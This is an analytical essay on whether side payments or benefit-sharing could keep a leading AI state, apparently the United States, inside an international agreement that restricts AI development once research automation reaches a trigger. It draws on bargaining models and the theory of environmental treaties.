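# Side payments and benefit-sharing to keep a leading AI state inside a triggered agreement

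## Agreements that take effect at a trigger, and why the leader might leave

The main restrictions in a triggered agreement between states start only when a stated condition, the trigger, is met. Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would have states leave AI development alone for now and promise to restrict it if AI reaches some milestone. Much of the debate in 2026 concerns one such milestone, the automation of AI research, when AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems.

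A triggered agreement is weakest when it takes effect. The state with the most advanced AI at that point, the leader, may have more to gain than ever from defecting (breaking or leaving the agreement to continue the restricted development). Other states could pay the leader to stay, or the leader could promise them a share of its later gains in return for terms under which it is willing to stop. Whether either would work depends on what the agreement requires and why the leader would want to leave.

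### Automated research as a trigger

Building a frontier AI model takes engineering (writing the code for experiments and training runs) and what researchers call taste (judging which experiments are worth running). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reviewed the evidence on both in August 2026. In engineering, the length of task that models can complete, measured by the time a human would need, has doubled about every seven months. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in June that Claude was already writing most of the code added to its own codebase. The evidence on taste is thinner, but in one open-ended safety project Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time achieved 23%. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted full automation by about 2028.

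"Full" matters here because IFP also uses "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that speeds up research, which began some time ago. A treaty needs a trigger between that and full automation. The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, proposes the "Automated Coder" in *How to pace the US frontier*, also from August 2026. This is the milestone at which an AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. The group members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030.

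The case for putting the trigger there is that if AI systems design their successors, each generation may produce the next one faster, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In IFP's most worrying scenario, jumps in capability that used to come with a major model release come every week or every day. Dangerous abilities would then arrive before anyone had built defences against them, and humans would see less of the work that produced them. A trigger set at the dangerous abilities would come too late, so Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, wants states to agree in advance on earlier warning signs, including a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself.

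A conditional promise is also politically attractive because people who doubt that research automation will speed anything up can accept a restriction they believe will never apply. For this reason, IFP hopes that concrete thresholds will let the opposing camps compromise. But the promise is fragile if people accept it because they don't expect to have to keep it.

### Three designs

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes the most treaty-like of the designs, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty with a two-part condition that does not involve research automation. A model must first exceed a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Earlier proposals put such thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations; this treaty would leave the number to national AI safety institutes. Auditors, including institute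 staff with access to the model's inner workings, would then examine the model at intervals during development. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, the member states would have to make sure that development of the model paused.

The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and its designers think it needs both the United States and China. The states themselves would enforce it. The pause would apply to the model that failed its audit. The most capable models tend to come from the leader, so the leader would probably be the first state to have to stop one of its own companies.

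IFP proposes an "if-then" version of pacing, the current term for deliberately moderating how fast developers build AI above a given capability level. The government would decide in advance which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. IFP's examples include a set rate of improvement from one model to the next, an AI-devised method of breaking a widely used encryption system, and a misalignment incident (one in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions) that does more than a set amount of harm. If AI research crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move computing power and staff out of the risky research. Companies could instead use these resources to serve existing models to customers, build applications, do safety work or strengthen society's defences.

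This is milder than a pause. IFP expects that paced progress could still be much faster than today's, and a breach would trigger only "consideration" of the shift in resources. IFP does not think automation justifies these measures yet. The guidelines would begin as American ones, but IFP recommends that Washington use its talks with Beijing to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying compliance.

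Employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, 2026. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprinted the text with 1,224 signatories, and the count later passed 1,300. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories warn that automated research could carry AI beyond human understanding or control, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. The letter contains no threshold and no action to follow one, and the signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now. They want to make a triggered agreement possible, and they turn to government because every company and every country is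 under competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Some of them have since gone further. In September, Amodei called for slower capability gains without waiting for a future milestone (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His November principles for AI legislation include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

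As of early December 2026, these ideas are still proposals, and no international agreement is in force that restricts AI development once a trigger is met. The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risk but have not reached such an agreement.

### Who leads, and by how much

At the end of 2026, the leader is the United States. Every other state is a laggard, a term that covers both China, a close rival, and countries with no frontier AI industry. In August 2026, IFP estimated that the US led China by about eight months in model capability and attributed the lead to having roughly ten times as much computing power. AI Futures Project estimated the lead at four to eight months that same month. Its more useful estimate is that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted entirely.

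The catch-up time is longer than the lead because Chinese developers draw on American work. They use algorithms that American researchers discovered, and they train their own models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). If American progress stopped, Chinese progress would therefore slow. The catch-up time is the most important figure for a triggered agreement because it is how long the leader could pause alone before losing its lead, and a year is enough time to try something but not enough to rely on.

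The United States may no longer be ahead when a trigger fires. The AI Futures forecasters' medians for the Automated Coder are up to four years away, while the US lead is less than a year. IFP warns that AI companies cannot currently stop a capable state from stealing a model's weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), and a well-timed theft could erase the lead overnight. China also generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2025, which matters for an industry that runs on data centres. However, IFP estimates that tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, together with measures against distillation, could in the best case extend the lead beyond two years.

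IFP recommends that the United States build a larger lead to gain time and bargaining power. A larger lead would provide both, but it would also increase what the United States gave up by stopping. A government that had worked for years to build a two-year lead might therefore be less willing to stop than today's government would be.

### Signing, staying and complying

A state in a triggered agreement faces three decisions. It first decides whether to sign. When the trigger fires, it decides whether to stay or withdraw, and withdrawing is often lawful because arms-control treaties commonly let a party leave on notice. If it stays, it has to keep deciding whether to comply or carry on in secret. According to IFP, each party adds to a common danger by automating its research, but gains economic or military power if it leaves its own share of the danger unmanaged, so it is tempted to claim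 restraint without practising it.

Signing the agreement is easier than staying in it. While the milestone is distant, the restrictions have no effect, and a government can tell itself that they may never apply. If it doesn't know who will be ahead, it also has a self-interested reason to sign, because the agreement works as insurance. The state gives up its chance of winning the race in return for protection against a rival winning it.

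Two friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to split any prize are in the same position. Both can be completely sincere when they agree, but the draw reveals who has the winning ticket. The winner then no longer needs the other's promise and bears the whole cost of the deal. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. A deal that both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and nothing will stop them.

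The comparison to insurance is imperfect because, in 2026, it is already partly known who will lead. American and Chinese officials both know that the United States is ahead, so the United States would sign with a fair idea of which side of the bargain it will end up on. The insurance is therefore worth less to Washington, and signing means giving up more, than if neither country knew who would lead.

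The other correction favours the agreement, because a leader that races ahead may lose control of what it builds, while a lottery winner who keeps the money faces no such danger. In illustrative figures, the AI Futures forecasters suppose a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover if development runs at full speed, and around 40% if the United States regulates by itself while staying ahead of China. A government that believed numbers like these would need very little persuading to stop, but one that had signed the same agreement and put the risk at 1% would focus mostly on what it could gain by continuing.

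Much of the public discussion treats the problem as one of trust. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. Wagman argues that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also restrained. That argument is correct but incomplete, and verification is the way to provide that confidence.

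But confidence that the laggards have stopped removes only the leader's fear of falling behind. The leader may still want to continue, perhaps even more so, since its lead would then grow unopposed. Wagman's remedy is therefore to penalize cheating as well as make it detectable. Payments instead make compliance worth more.

A leader that wants to leave can also do so less openly, by denying that the trigger has fired. Its own companies hold most of the evidence on research automation, such as how they divide their computing power, which tasks they delegate to AI, and how far their internal models are ahead of public ones. IFP notes that almost none of this evidence falls under any disclosure requirement. An honest dispute about the evidence could also delay the agreement, and the AI Futures forecasters worry that by the time everyone agrees that the Automated Coder has arrived, AI may have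 passed more dangerous milestones.

A leader that stays in the agreement at the trigger will still be tempted to leave later. The chips that developers are barred from using to advance capabilities still exist, and the AI Futures forecasters call such a stock "dry tinder" because it could feed a very fast burst of progress if the agreement collapsed. The longer everyone complies, the more a state might gain from being the first to stop, so a payment that was large enough at the trigger could be too small three years later.

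### Paying the leader, or promising the laggards a share

A side payment is something of value that a party receives for joining or complying with an agreement, beyond any benefit from the agreement's restrictions. To keep the leader in, laggards could offer it money, trade concessions, or access to materials and markets. The leader would lose these benefits by leaving, which gives it a direct reason to stay.

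With benefit-sharing, the leader instead gives other states part of the gains from AI, as money, resources or access to systems, without much changing the balance of power. A transfer that does change it, by handing over advanced capabilities or a say in controlling them, is called power-sharing. The argument for using benefit-sharing to keep the leader in an agreement is that the leader can slow down without risking its lead only if the laggards slow down too. They have little reason to accept terms that freeze them in second place, and a share of the later gains gives them a reason to accept.

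Existing proposals are aimed mostly at the laggards. Scholefield and colleagues count benefit-sharing among the most promising incentives, along with trade restrictions against states outside the agreement, but they present it mainly as a way to attract states that are not at the forefront of AI. They also mention that benefit-sharing may appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market, but that falls well short of a reason to give up a decisive lead.

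The two remedies also expose different parties to risk. A leader paid in instalments risks losing the payments once its lead has gone. If the laggards accept a promise instead, they have to hold back now and trust a state that may be too strong for anyone to enforce the promise when it falls due.

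## What a payment must achieve to keep the leader in

A side payment works if it makes the leader prefer complying to defecting. Let C be the value of complying to the leader, including the benefit of everyone else's restraint, and let T be the payment. If the leader defects, it may win a prize W, such as military superiority or the income from much more capable AI. But it also incurs a penalty s from other states, such as sanctions, and it takes a risk d, by its own estimate, that defection will end in disaster. If disaster is worth 0, the leader stays when

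C + T ≥ (1 − d)W − s

The left side is what the leader gets by staying, and the right side is what it can expect from leaving. W already accounts for the chance that the leader defects and still loses the race, so a prize of 400 that it has a 75% chance of winning counts as 300.

The closest published version of this condition is in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on chips that could verify or enforce AI treaties. It leaves out the payment and the penalty and sets the value of cooperating at 1. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating and an uncontrolled race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state gains by defecting only if going first gives it at least a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperating, defection becomes very tempting unless the risk is also much higher. The report mentions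 in passing that a laggard could offer concessions to a leader that is not interested in an equal agreement. T is the size of those concessions.

A unit of payment and a unit of penalty have the same effect in the condition. They differ in who bears the burden and when, because laggards pay T for as long as the agreement succeeds but carry out the penalty only if it fails. The penalty must also be one that laggards could still impose on a state that had just won the race.

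### The bargaining range

The leader will accept no less than (1 − d)W − s − C, the amount that makes the two sides of the condition equal. The laggards will pay no more than the difference between what they get if the leader complies and what they get if it defects. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026), a game theory paper, gives the general rule that when a payment depends on the recipient's conduct, the payer will pay up to the loss it would otherwise suffer, and the recipient will accept anything that covers its gain from deviating.

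The bargaining range is the set of payments between the least the leader will accept and the most the laggards will pay. The term comes from the study of war, where *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) used it for the settlements that two states would both prefer to fighting. If the leader's minimum is higher than the laggards' maximum, the range is empty and no payment will satisfy both sides.

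A payment moves value between states without creating any. If the states' combined value from the leader's defection exceeds their combined value from its compliance, by their own estimates, no payment is both large enough for the leader to accept and small enough for the others to be willing to make. Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay prove in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics* that two states with full information and enough money always settle on the policy with the greatest combined value, whichever state is stronger.

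That policy need not be restraint, because a leader that valued its prize highly enough would pay the laggards to let it continue. The United States struck a similar deal with Brazil after the World Trade Organization ruled in 2008 against American cotton subsidies that hurt Brazilian exporters. It agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year and kept the subsidies.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real values. Suppose complying is worth 100 to the leader and the penalty for defecting is 20. The laggards together get 60 if the leader complies. If it defects, they get 10 without a disaster and 0 with one, or 10(1 − d) on average, where d is the probability of disaster.

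Before the trigger, the prize is 150 and the leader puts the risk of disaster at 0.2. Defecting is worth 0.8 × 150 − 20 = 100, the same as complying, so the leader is just willing to stay without a payment.

When the trigger fires, the prize doubles to 300. Defecting is now worth 220 to the leader, so it needs a payment of 120 to stay. The laggards would get 60 with the agreement and 8 without it, so they will pay at most 52, and there is no deal. To close the remaining gap of 68 with penalties, they would have to raise the penalty s from 20 to 88.

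| Prize (W) | Leader's estimate of risk (d) | Least the leader needs | Most the laggards will pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.2 | 0 | 52 | Leader stays without payment |
| 300 | 0.2 | 120 | 52 | No deal |
| 300 | 0.5 | 30 | 55 | Any payment from 30 to 55 works |
| 300 | 0.6 | 0 | 56 | Leader stays without payment |

After the trigger, payments affect whether the leader stays only if its estimate of the risk is between about 0.42 and 0.60. Below that range, keeping the leader in costs more than the laggards will pay, and above it the leader stays without payment. A bigger prize makes the range higher and narrower, at about 0.70 to 0.80 when W = 600.

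The leader's beliefs about risk matter much more here than the laggards' money. Each 0.1 increase in the leader's estimate of d lowers its price by 30. Evidence that raised the estimate from 0.2 to 0.5 would therefore lower the price by 90, more than the laggards would ever pay. The laggards' estimate hardly matters, because they lose nearly everything if the leader defects, whether or not it keeps control of its AI.

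The example also assumes that the laggards know how large a payment the leader needs. But the leader knows more than they do about its unreleased models, and it has a reason to play down the risk so it can ask for more. Suppose the laggards think d is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.55. The leader needs 45 in the first case and 15 in the second. An offer of 45 is certain to succeed and leaves the laggards with 15. An offer of 15 leaves them with 45 if it succeeds and 5.5 if it fails, which averages about 25. The laggards do better on average with the low offer, so half the time they lose an agreement that both sides wanted. Kennard and colleagues prove more generally that bargaining can fail when one state doesn't know how well the other would do without a deal. They also find that allowing side payments sometimes makes failure more likely.

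### Paying in instalments

If the laggards pay the full sum upfront, the leader can take the money and defect. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) raises this objection to lump sums in the opposite case, where a leader pays a laggard to drop out of a technology race. The obvious answer is to pay in instalments and stop if the leader defects.

Let G be the one-time gain from defecting, and suppose that the laggards pay t after each period in which the leader has complied. The leader values a payment one period later at a fraction δ of the same payment now, a payment two periods later at δ², and so on. The whole series is worth t + δt + δ²t + …, which adds up to t/(1 − δ), so the leader stays if

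t/(1 − δ) ≥ G

In the example, the shortfall G is 120, so the instalment must be at least 12 if δ is 0.9 and at least 60 if δ is 0.5.

The fraction δ reflects both patience and the chance that the payments will continue. A government that values next year's money at 95% of this year's, and gives the agreement a 95% chance of surviving the year, has a δ of about 0.9. If the government is just as patient but gives the agreement a 53% chance, its δ is about 0.5.

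This is why a leader that expects to be beyond the others' reach soon has a low δ. It expects to leave once they can't punish it and have little to offer that it couldn't get for itself, so it counts only the instalments due before then. The laggards can predict this, which gives them less reason to start paying. A known final date is even worse, because just before the last instalment the leader compares a single payment with the whole of G.

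A leader can come closer to that point even while it complies. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries during which the supply of computing power keeps doubling every six months. If a decisive lead is twelve months of progress at full speed, a leader that defects on the first day needs twelve months to gain it. A leader that defects after a year's pause needs about seven months, and one that defects after two years needs less than four, even though neither country's visible capabilities have changed.

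Instalments are also expensive when the laggards are more patient than the leader. If the leader's δ is 0.5, it must receive 60 per period. Laggards with a δ of 0.9 would put the cost of those payments at 600, five times what they are worth to the leader.

Models of bargaining under shifting power support the same conclusion. Powell (2004) traces several kinds of breakdown, including coups and wars, to a combination of limited resources, an inability to commit to future transfers and rapidly changing circumstances. In one of the models by Kennard and colleagues, a state that is about to become stronger can compensate its rival in advance. This works for moderate shifts in power, but if the budget is limited, no peaceful deal exists once the shift is large enough.

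Someone also has to verify the leader's compliance before each instalment, and the money for that comes out of the same gains. In Gan's main example, which also uses illustrative payoffs, cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race. At the start of the pause, each country has to spend 0.86 of that on enough monitoring to deter secret development. This cost rises to about 1.46 by month 18 and exceeds the gain shortly before month 19. The amount the follower could spare for a side payment therefore falls from 0.64 to almost nothing.

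The payment can also weaken the follower's own commitment. If the follower in this example had to pay the leader 0.3 whenever both had complied, cooperation would be worth only 1.2 more to it than a race. Cheating would then be more tempting, and enough monitoring to deter it would reduce the follower's payoff by nearly 1.4. Because that loss exceeds the 1.2 gain from cooperating, the follower would cause the agreement to fail on the first day.

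### Doubts about the values

Setting disaster at 0 doesn't understate it if C and W both measure how much better things are than disaster. C then has to include everything the country would lose in a disaster, so it is a very strong claim that the prize, W, is three times as large. Without payments or penalties, the leader complies once d is above 1 − C/W. (The report on chips gives this threshold as C/W, but its inequality implies 1 − C/W.) The threshold is 67% if the prize is three times C and 33% if it is one and a half times C.

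*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026, instead measures gains and losses relative to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough for each side to prefer pausing when the other pauses. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. The first case is equivalent to setting the prize only one-ninth larger than C. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also assigns disaster an explicit negative value, which can reverse the result of the worked example. If disaster is worth −300 to the leader and −300 to the laggards, then at W = 300 and d = 0.2 the leader needs a payment of only 60, and the laggards will pay up to 112.

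Published estimates of the risk vary widely. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume a 15% chance of catastrophe for a state that races. They base this partly on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction or permanent loss of control. The AI Futures forecasters' illustrative figure for development at full speed was 75%. In the worked example, payments would not change the leader's decision at either figure. At 15%, the leader would need 135 to stay and the laggards would offer less than 52, while at 75% it would stay without payment.

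The risk and the prize may also rise together. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state has reason to race only if it thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that if this is true, racing makes great-power war and loss of control more likely. If so, a leader that doubled its estimate of the prize when the trigger fired would also have to raise its estimate of the risk. In the example, it would stay in the agreement without payment if d rose from 0.2 to 0.6, but one piece of news is unlikely to raise d that much.

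The prize could also be smaller than governments imagine. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not allow a reliable first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against one. If so, an American lead would not let Washington safely invade China, and much of the supposed value of dominance would disappear. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about the technology. A mistaken belief in a huge prize would therefore raise the payment needed to keep the leader in just as much as a real prize would.

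How much the leader loses by complying depends on the agreement's terms. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses can still win the race later. The following figures, calculated from their formulas, assume that the winner takes everything and there is little technological uncertainty. Two evenly matched states will both pause if loss of control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A leader with an 88% chance of winning if both pause will pause as long as its rival does, however small the harm from loss of control. The laggard will pause only if loss of control is at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good.

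In that model, the laggard, not the leader, needs an inducement, because the pause protects the leader's position. An agreement that preserves the lead and eventually lets development resume therefore gives the leader a higher C than a permanent ban would. The laggards don't have to pay for the difference, but they do have to accept staying behind. C may also rise if the leader is unsure of winning and the agreement offers it a secure share of the future.

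All of this arithmetic assumes the leader can compare security with money. Kennard and colleagues build that assumption into their model by treating a side payment as easily converted into cash. A government might reasonably answer that no sum would compensate it for military inferiority. Fearon thought an indivisible prize might leave no bargaining range, and being the only state with superintelligence looks like such a prize. Powell (2006) disagrees, arguing that the range still exists and the difficulty is committing to a deal within it. The laggards may still have to offer something other than money, and it would have to improve the leader's security enough to keep it in the agreement.

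### Who would lose inside the leading state

Roussel and colleagues model a state as a single actor with one C and one W, and they list this simplification among the limits of their model. They note that an American governing party also has to think about the next election. If the laggards paid the US Treasury, the companies that had to stop would not automatically receive anything.

AI companies could still sell their existing models during a pause, but they would lose growth, and they have spent heavily in anticipation of it. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and about $895 billion in future spending commitments. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to cover those commitments. They might be manageable if revenue kept multiplying,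 but a pause that flattened revenue could leave the company unable to pay.

Investors would lose immediately, because share prices depend on expected growth. According to Martin in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety concerns would delay its offering. AI stocks fell that week after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown, before anyone had slowed down.

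The losses would spread to lenders, landlords and suppliers. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) adds up the future commitments of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. If a pause made a tenth of those commitments worthless, the loss would be about $300 billion. Martin also cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027, so a sharp cut would affect people who own no AI shares.

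These figures are not estimates of what a pause would cost. People inside the companies have called for pacing, so not all of the companies oppose slowing down. A binding agreement would also restrain their competitors, but it would not restore the growth that investors had paid for.

A payment large enough to compensate the country as a whole might therefore still fail politically. The government could pass part of it on to the companies, or the laggards could offer the companies a direct benefit, such as access to new markets. Timing would remain a problem, because share prices would fall on the day of the announcement while the instalments would arrive over many years, some of them after the next election.

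## Side payments in the theory of treaties

Most of the theory of side payments comes from environmental economics. A state that cuts its pollution bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to other states, so economists have asked whether those states could pay it to join a treaty and stay in. Their answers depend on how many states are involved, how much they differ and when the payments are made.

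### What counts as a side payment

The useful baseline for recognising a side payment is what the state would have had if nobody had proposed the agreement.

If China stops its large training runs because the United States has stopped its own, that is reciprocal restraint, not a side payment. The case is harder to classify if China also cancels a data centre that the agreement would have let it finish, but this is a side payment in kind because it goes beyond the common rules. *Side-payments*, Sælen's study of climate treaties, lists extra restraint of this kind as an inducement, alongside money, technology, market access and security guarantees.

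Issue linkage makes two bargains conditional on each other. Suppose China guarantees the United States a supply of rare-earth metals for as long as the United States complies with the AI agreement. The guarantee is a side payment if China gets only compliance in return. If the United States must also lower its tariffs, the two states have linked a trade deal to the AI deal, and a dispute over either can end both.

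Sanctions relief is a side payment only if the sanctions would have existed without the agreement. Suppose the laggards tax American cloud services a month before the trigger and offer to remove the tax if the United States stays in. Removing it would leave the United States no better off than if the agreement had never come up, so the tax is a penalty and its removal is not compensation. If the tax came from an old, unrelated dispute, removing it would be a real gain and therefore a side payment.

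Extortion is the hardest case to tell apart from genuine compensation. A leader that wants to build a dangerous system and takes money to give it up is being compensated for something it valued. It is extortion if the leader had already decided against the system but announces a training run so that others will pay to have it cancelled. The difference is whether the leader would go ahead if nobody could pay, which the laggards can't observe because they see the same announcement in both cases.

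### Agreements that enforce themselves

No court or police force can make a state keep a treaty. Economists therefore look for self-enforcing agreements, in which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining if all the others keep to their choices. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, also requires that every member do better than it would with no cooperation, and that no member gain by staying in and cheating.

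*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements among Asymmetric Countries and Welfare* (Sakamoto 2011) starts from a simple model in which each state either cuts its pollution or doesn't. Each state that cuts brings a benefit of 1 to every state, itself included, and bears a cost greater than 1. No state will cut by itself, although all of them would be better off if all did.

Suppose the cost is 2.5. Two members would each get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 from cutting, so they won't cut. Three members would each get 0.5. If one of them left, the other two would stop cutting and the leaver would get 0, so all three stay. With a fourth member, each would get 1.5, but any of the four could get 3 by leaving, because the other three would keep cutting. The agreement settles at three members, the smallest group that gains from cutting, whether the world has ten states or two hundred.

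Repeating the game gives only limited help in enforcing a treaty. States can threaten to punish a defector in later rounds, but punishment also hurts the states that carry it out. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) requires that states be willing to carry out the punishment even when they could renegotiate instead. Under that requirement, an agreement among all the world's states holds only if the total gains from cooperating are small.

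### Why money alone adds little, and when it adds more

The three existing members could gain by paying a fourth state to join, because its cuts are worth 3 to them and it gives up only 1.5. But once it has joined, each of the four could get 3 by walking out, or 12 in all, and the agreement gives them only 6 in total. Payments can only redistribute that 6, so at least one state would still gain by leaving.

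*Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, 2008) proves that, in general, payments among members can hold an agreement together only if the members' combined payoff inside it is greater than the sum of what each would get if it alone left. In the paper's own model, where states choose how much to cut emissions, an agreement among identical states never has more than three members, and payments don't help because every state has the same reason to leave.

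Scott Barrett's 2001 paper *International Cooperation for Sale* examines what changes when states differ. As Sælen describes the model, rich and poor states each either pollute or cut pollution, and both the costs and the benefits of cutting are larger for the rich. The following example illustrates the mechanism with numbers that are not Barrett's. It adds 50 poor states to the rich states in the example above. Each poor state bears a cost of 2.2 if it cuts and gains practically nothing when any state cuts.

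1. Without payments, three rich states cut and no poor state does.
2. The three rich members offer each poor state 2.4 to cut. This more than covers its cost, so all 50 accept.
3. The bill is 120, or 40 for each rich member. With 53 states cutting, each rich member gets 53 − 2.5 − 40 = 10.5, compared with 0.5 before.
4. A rich member could leave to save its 40. But a poor state's cuts are worth only 2 to the remaining two, less than the 2.4 they cost, so those two stop paying. They also stop cutting, and the leaver gets 0. All three therefore stay.

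Payments have raised the number of states that cut from 3 to 53. They work here because everyone knows the poor states would never cut unpaid. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge report Barrett's explanation that strong asymmetry in effect commits some states to staying out of any agreement without payments. Among identical states, however, every payer would rather receive the money.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If cuts cost the poor states only 1.8, two rich states would gain from paying them without the third's help, and the third would leave. Fujita (2006), in *A comment on "International Cooperation for Sale"*, found that Barrett's solution needs a condition that usually does not hold. According to Sælen, Fujita also showed that Barrett's numerical example was not an equilibrium.

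Later work supports the broader claim, with a refinement about which differences matter. For Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, differences in the cost of cutting pollution hardly help, while differences in the damage that states suffer help a great deal. Their formulas imply that one state suffering ten times as much damage as each of the others could pay five of them to stay in, and one suffering twenty times as much could pay nine. Only one or two high-damage states ever do the buying. (Sælen notes that another economist has alleged errors in the published version of this paper too.)

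Sælen simulated the same idea with data on real countries. In the simulation, one or two large emitters could start a club that grew to cover a substantial share of world emissions, provided the global benefits of cutting emissions were about three times the costs. The payments came to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Sælen assumed that members keep their promises, which is the assumption most in doubt once an agreement is triggered.

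In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett argues that agreeing who should pay whom is easier than enforcing the agreement, and that without credible enforcement payments have "virtually no effect". The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, paid developing countries to take part. In Barrett's reading, that shifted the problem from getting rich states to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay. A threat to restrict trade with states outside the treaty kept members in, and the payments made that threat fair to countries that couldn't afford to comply.

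### When the money should move

Instalments that follow each period of compliance protect the payer, but the recipient has to trust that the money will come. Kerr, Lippert and Lou (2019), in *Financial Transfers and Climate Cooperation*, compare payment on results with payment at two earlier stages. In their model, a state first invests in green technology, which makes low emissions cheaper, and then chooses how much to emit. Other states can pay it before it invests, after it invests but before it emits, or after they have seen its emissions.

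If the payers can't bind themselves, payment on results costs the least whenever it works, but payment after the investment works in the widest range of cases. Under the other two schedules, a state may skimp on the investment and then find low emissions too expensive. The advantage of paying after the investment is greatest for a small state that has little green technology, would find it expensive to acquire and has to cut its emissions a lot.

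The trade-off disappears if the payers give the money in advance to a trusted third party, which passes it on only if emissions turn out low. The payers then save nothing by breaking their promise, and the recipient gets nothing until it has performed. This arrangement sustains cooperation in at least as many cases as paying after the investment, at the lower cost of paying on results.

In an AI agreement, the equivalent of the green investment would be a step that makes defection less rewarding, such as dismantling chips or moving them to inspected sites. Inspectors could confirm the step before any money moved, and the leader would have less computing power to restart with. But the leader couldn't quickly recover what it had given up, so it would need to trust the laggards to pay. A third party could reassure the leader by holding the payment in cash or gold. It couldn't hold access to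 the Chinese market or a promise of military restraint, because the state that granted either could take it back.

### Kapstein on credibility

Kapstein (2025) argues in *Side Payments in World Politics* that side payments work only when they are credible, which requires the parties to make "binding agreements". States have no one to enforce such agreements, so each discounts the other's promises, which lowers the expected value of cooperation for both.

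Princeton SPIA's *When Do Side Payments Between Countries Generate Positive Results?* sets out the conditions for side payments to work, which Kapstein drew from a review of theory and actual deals. The two sides must want different things from the negotiation, and the payment must not be too great a political or economic burden. Payments may fail if states can benefit from the agreement without contributing, or if either government lacks credibility. Kapstein also expects payments to be ongoing, and therefore usually small.

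The main case of side payments is climate finance. A rich country whose voters care about the climate may want a poorer country to join an agreement, while voters in the poorer country care more about growth and poverty. They can both gain if the rich country pays the poorer one to join. But industrial countries have paid billions less than they promised, and recipients have learned to doubt new promises. Kapstein applies the same reasoning to military alliances, where states also offer payments to bring in partners.

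As with instalments, the laggards have to promise more to a leader that doubts they will pay. The larger promise costs them more to keep, which gives the leader another reason to doubt it.

By these standards, paying a leading AI state is unpromising. The two sides do want different things, since the laggards fear American dominance and the United States may value it. But the payments would probably be large and continue for years, and a laggard that contributed nothing would benefit from American restraint as much as one that paid.

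### Rewarding the threat to leave

If the leader can collect money by threatening to defect, other states have a reason to become the leader, and the leader has a reason to exaggerate its willingness to defect. Economists call this moral hazard, which occurs when protection against a bad outcome encourages the behaviour that leads to it.

According to Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, Hoel and Schneider (1997) found that the prospect of a payment makes a state less willing to join a treaty without one. In Hoel and Schneider's model, if some states would stay out of an agreement without payments, making payments available reduces the number that join. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge think this result depends on how the model represents social pressure to join, and their own model gives the opposite result when damage differs greatly between states.

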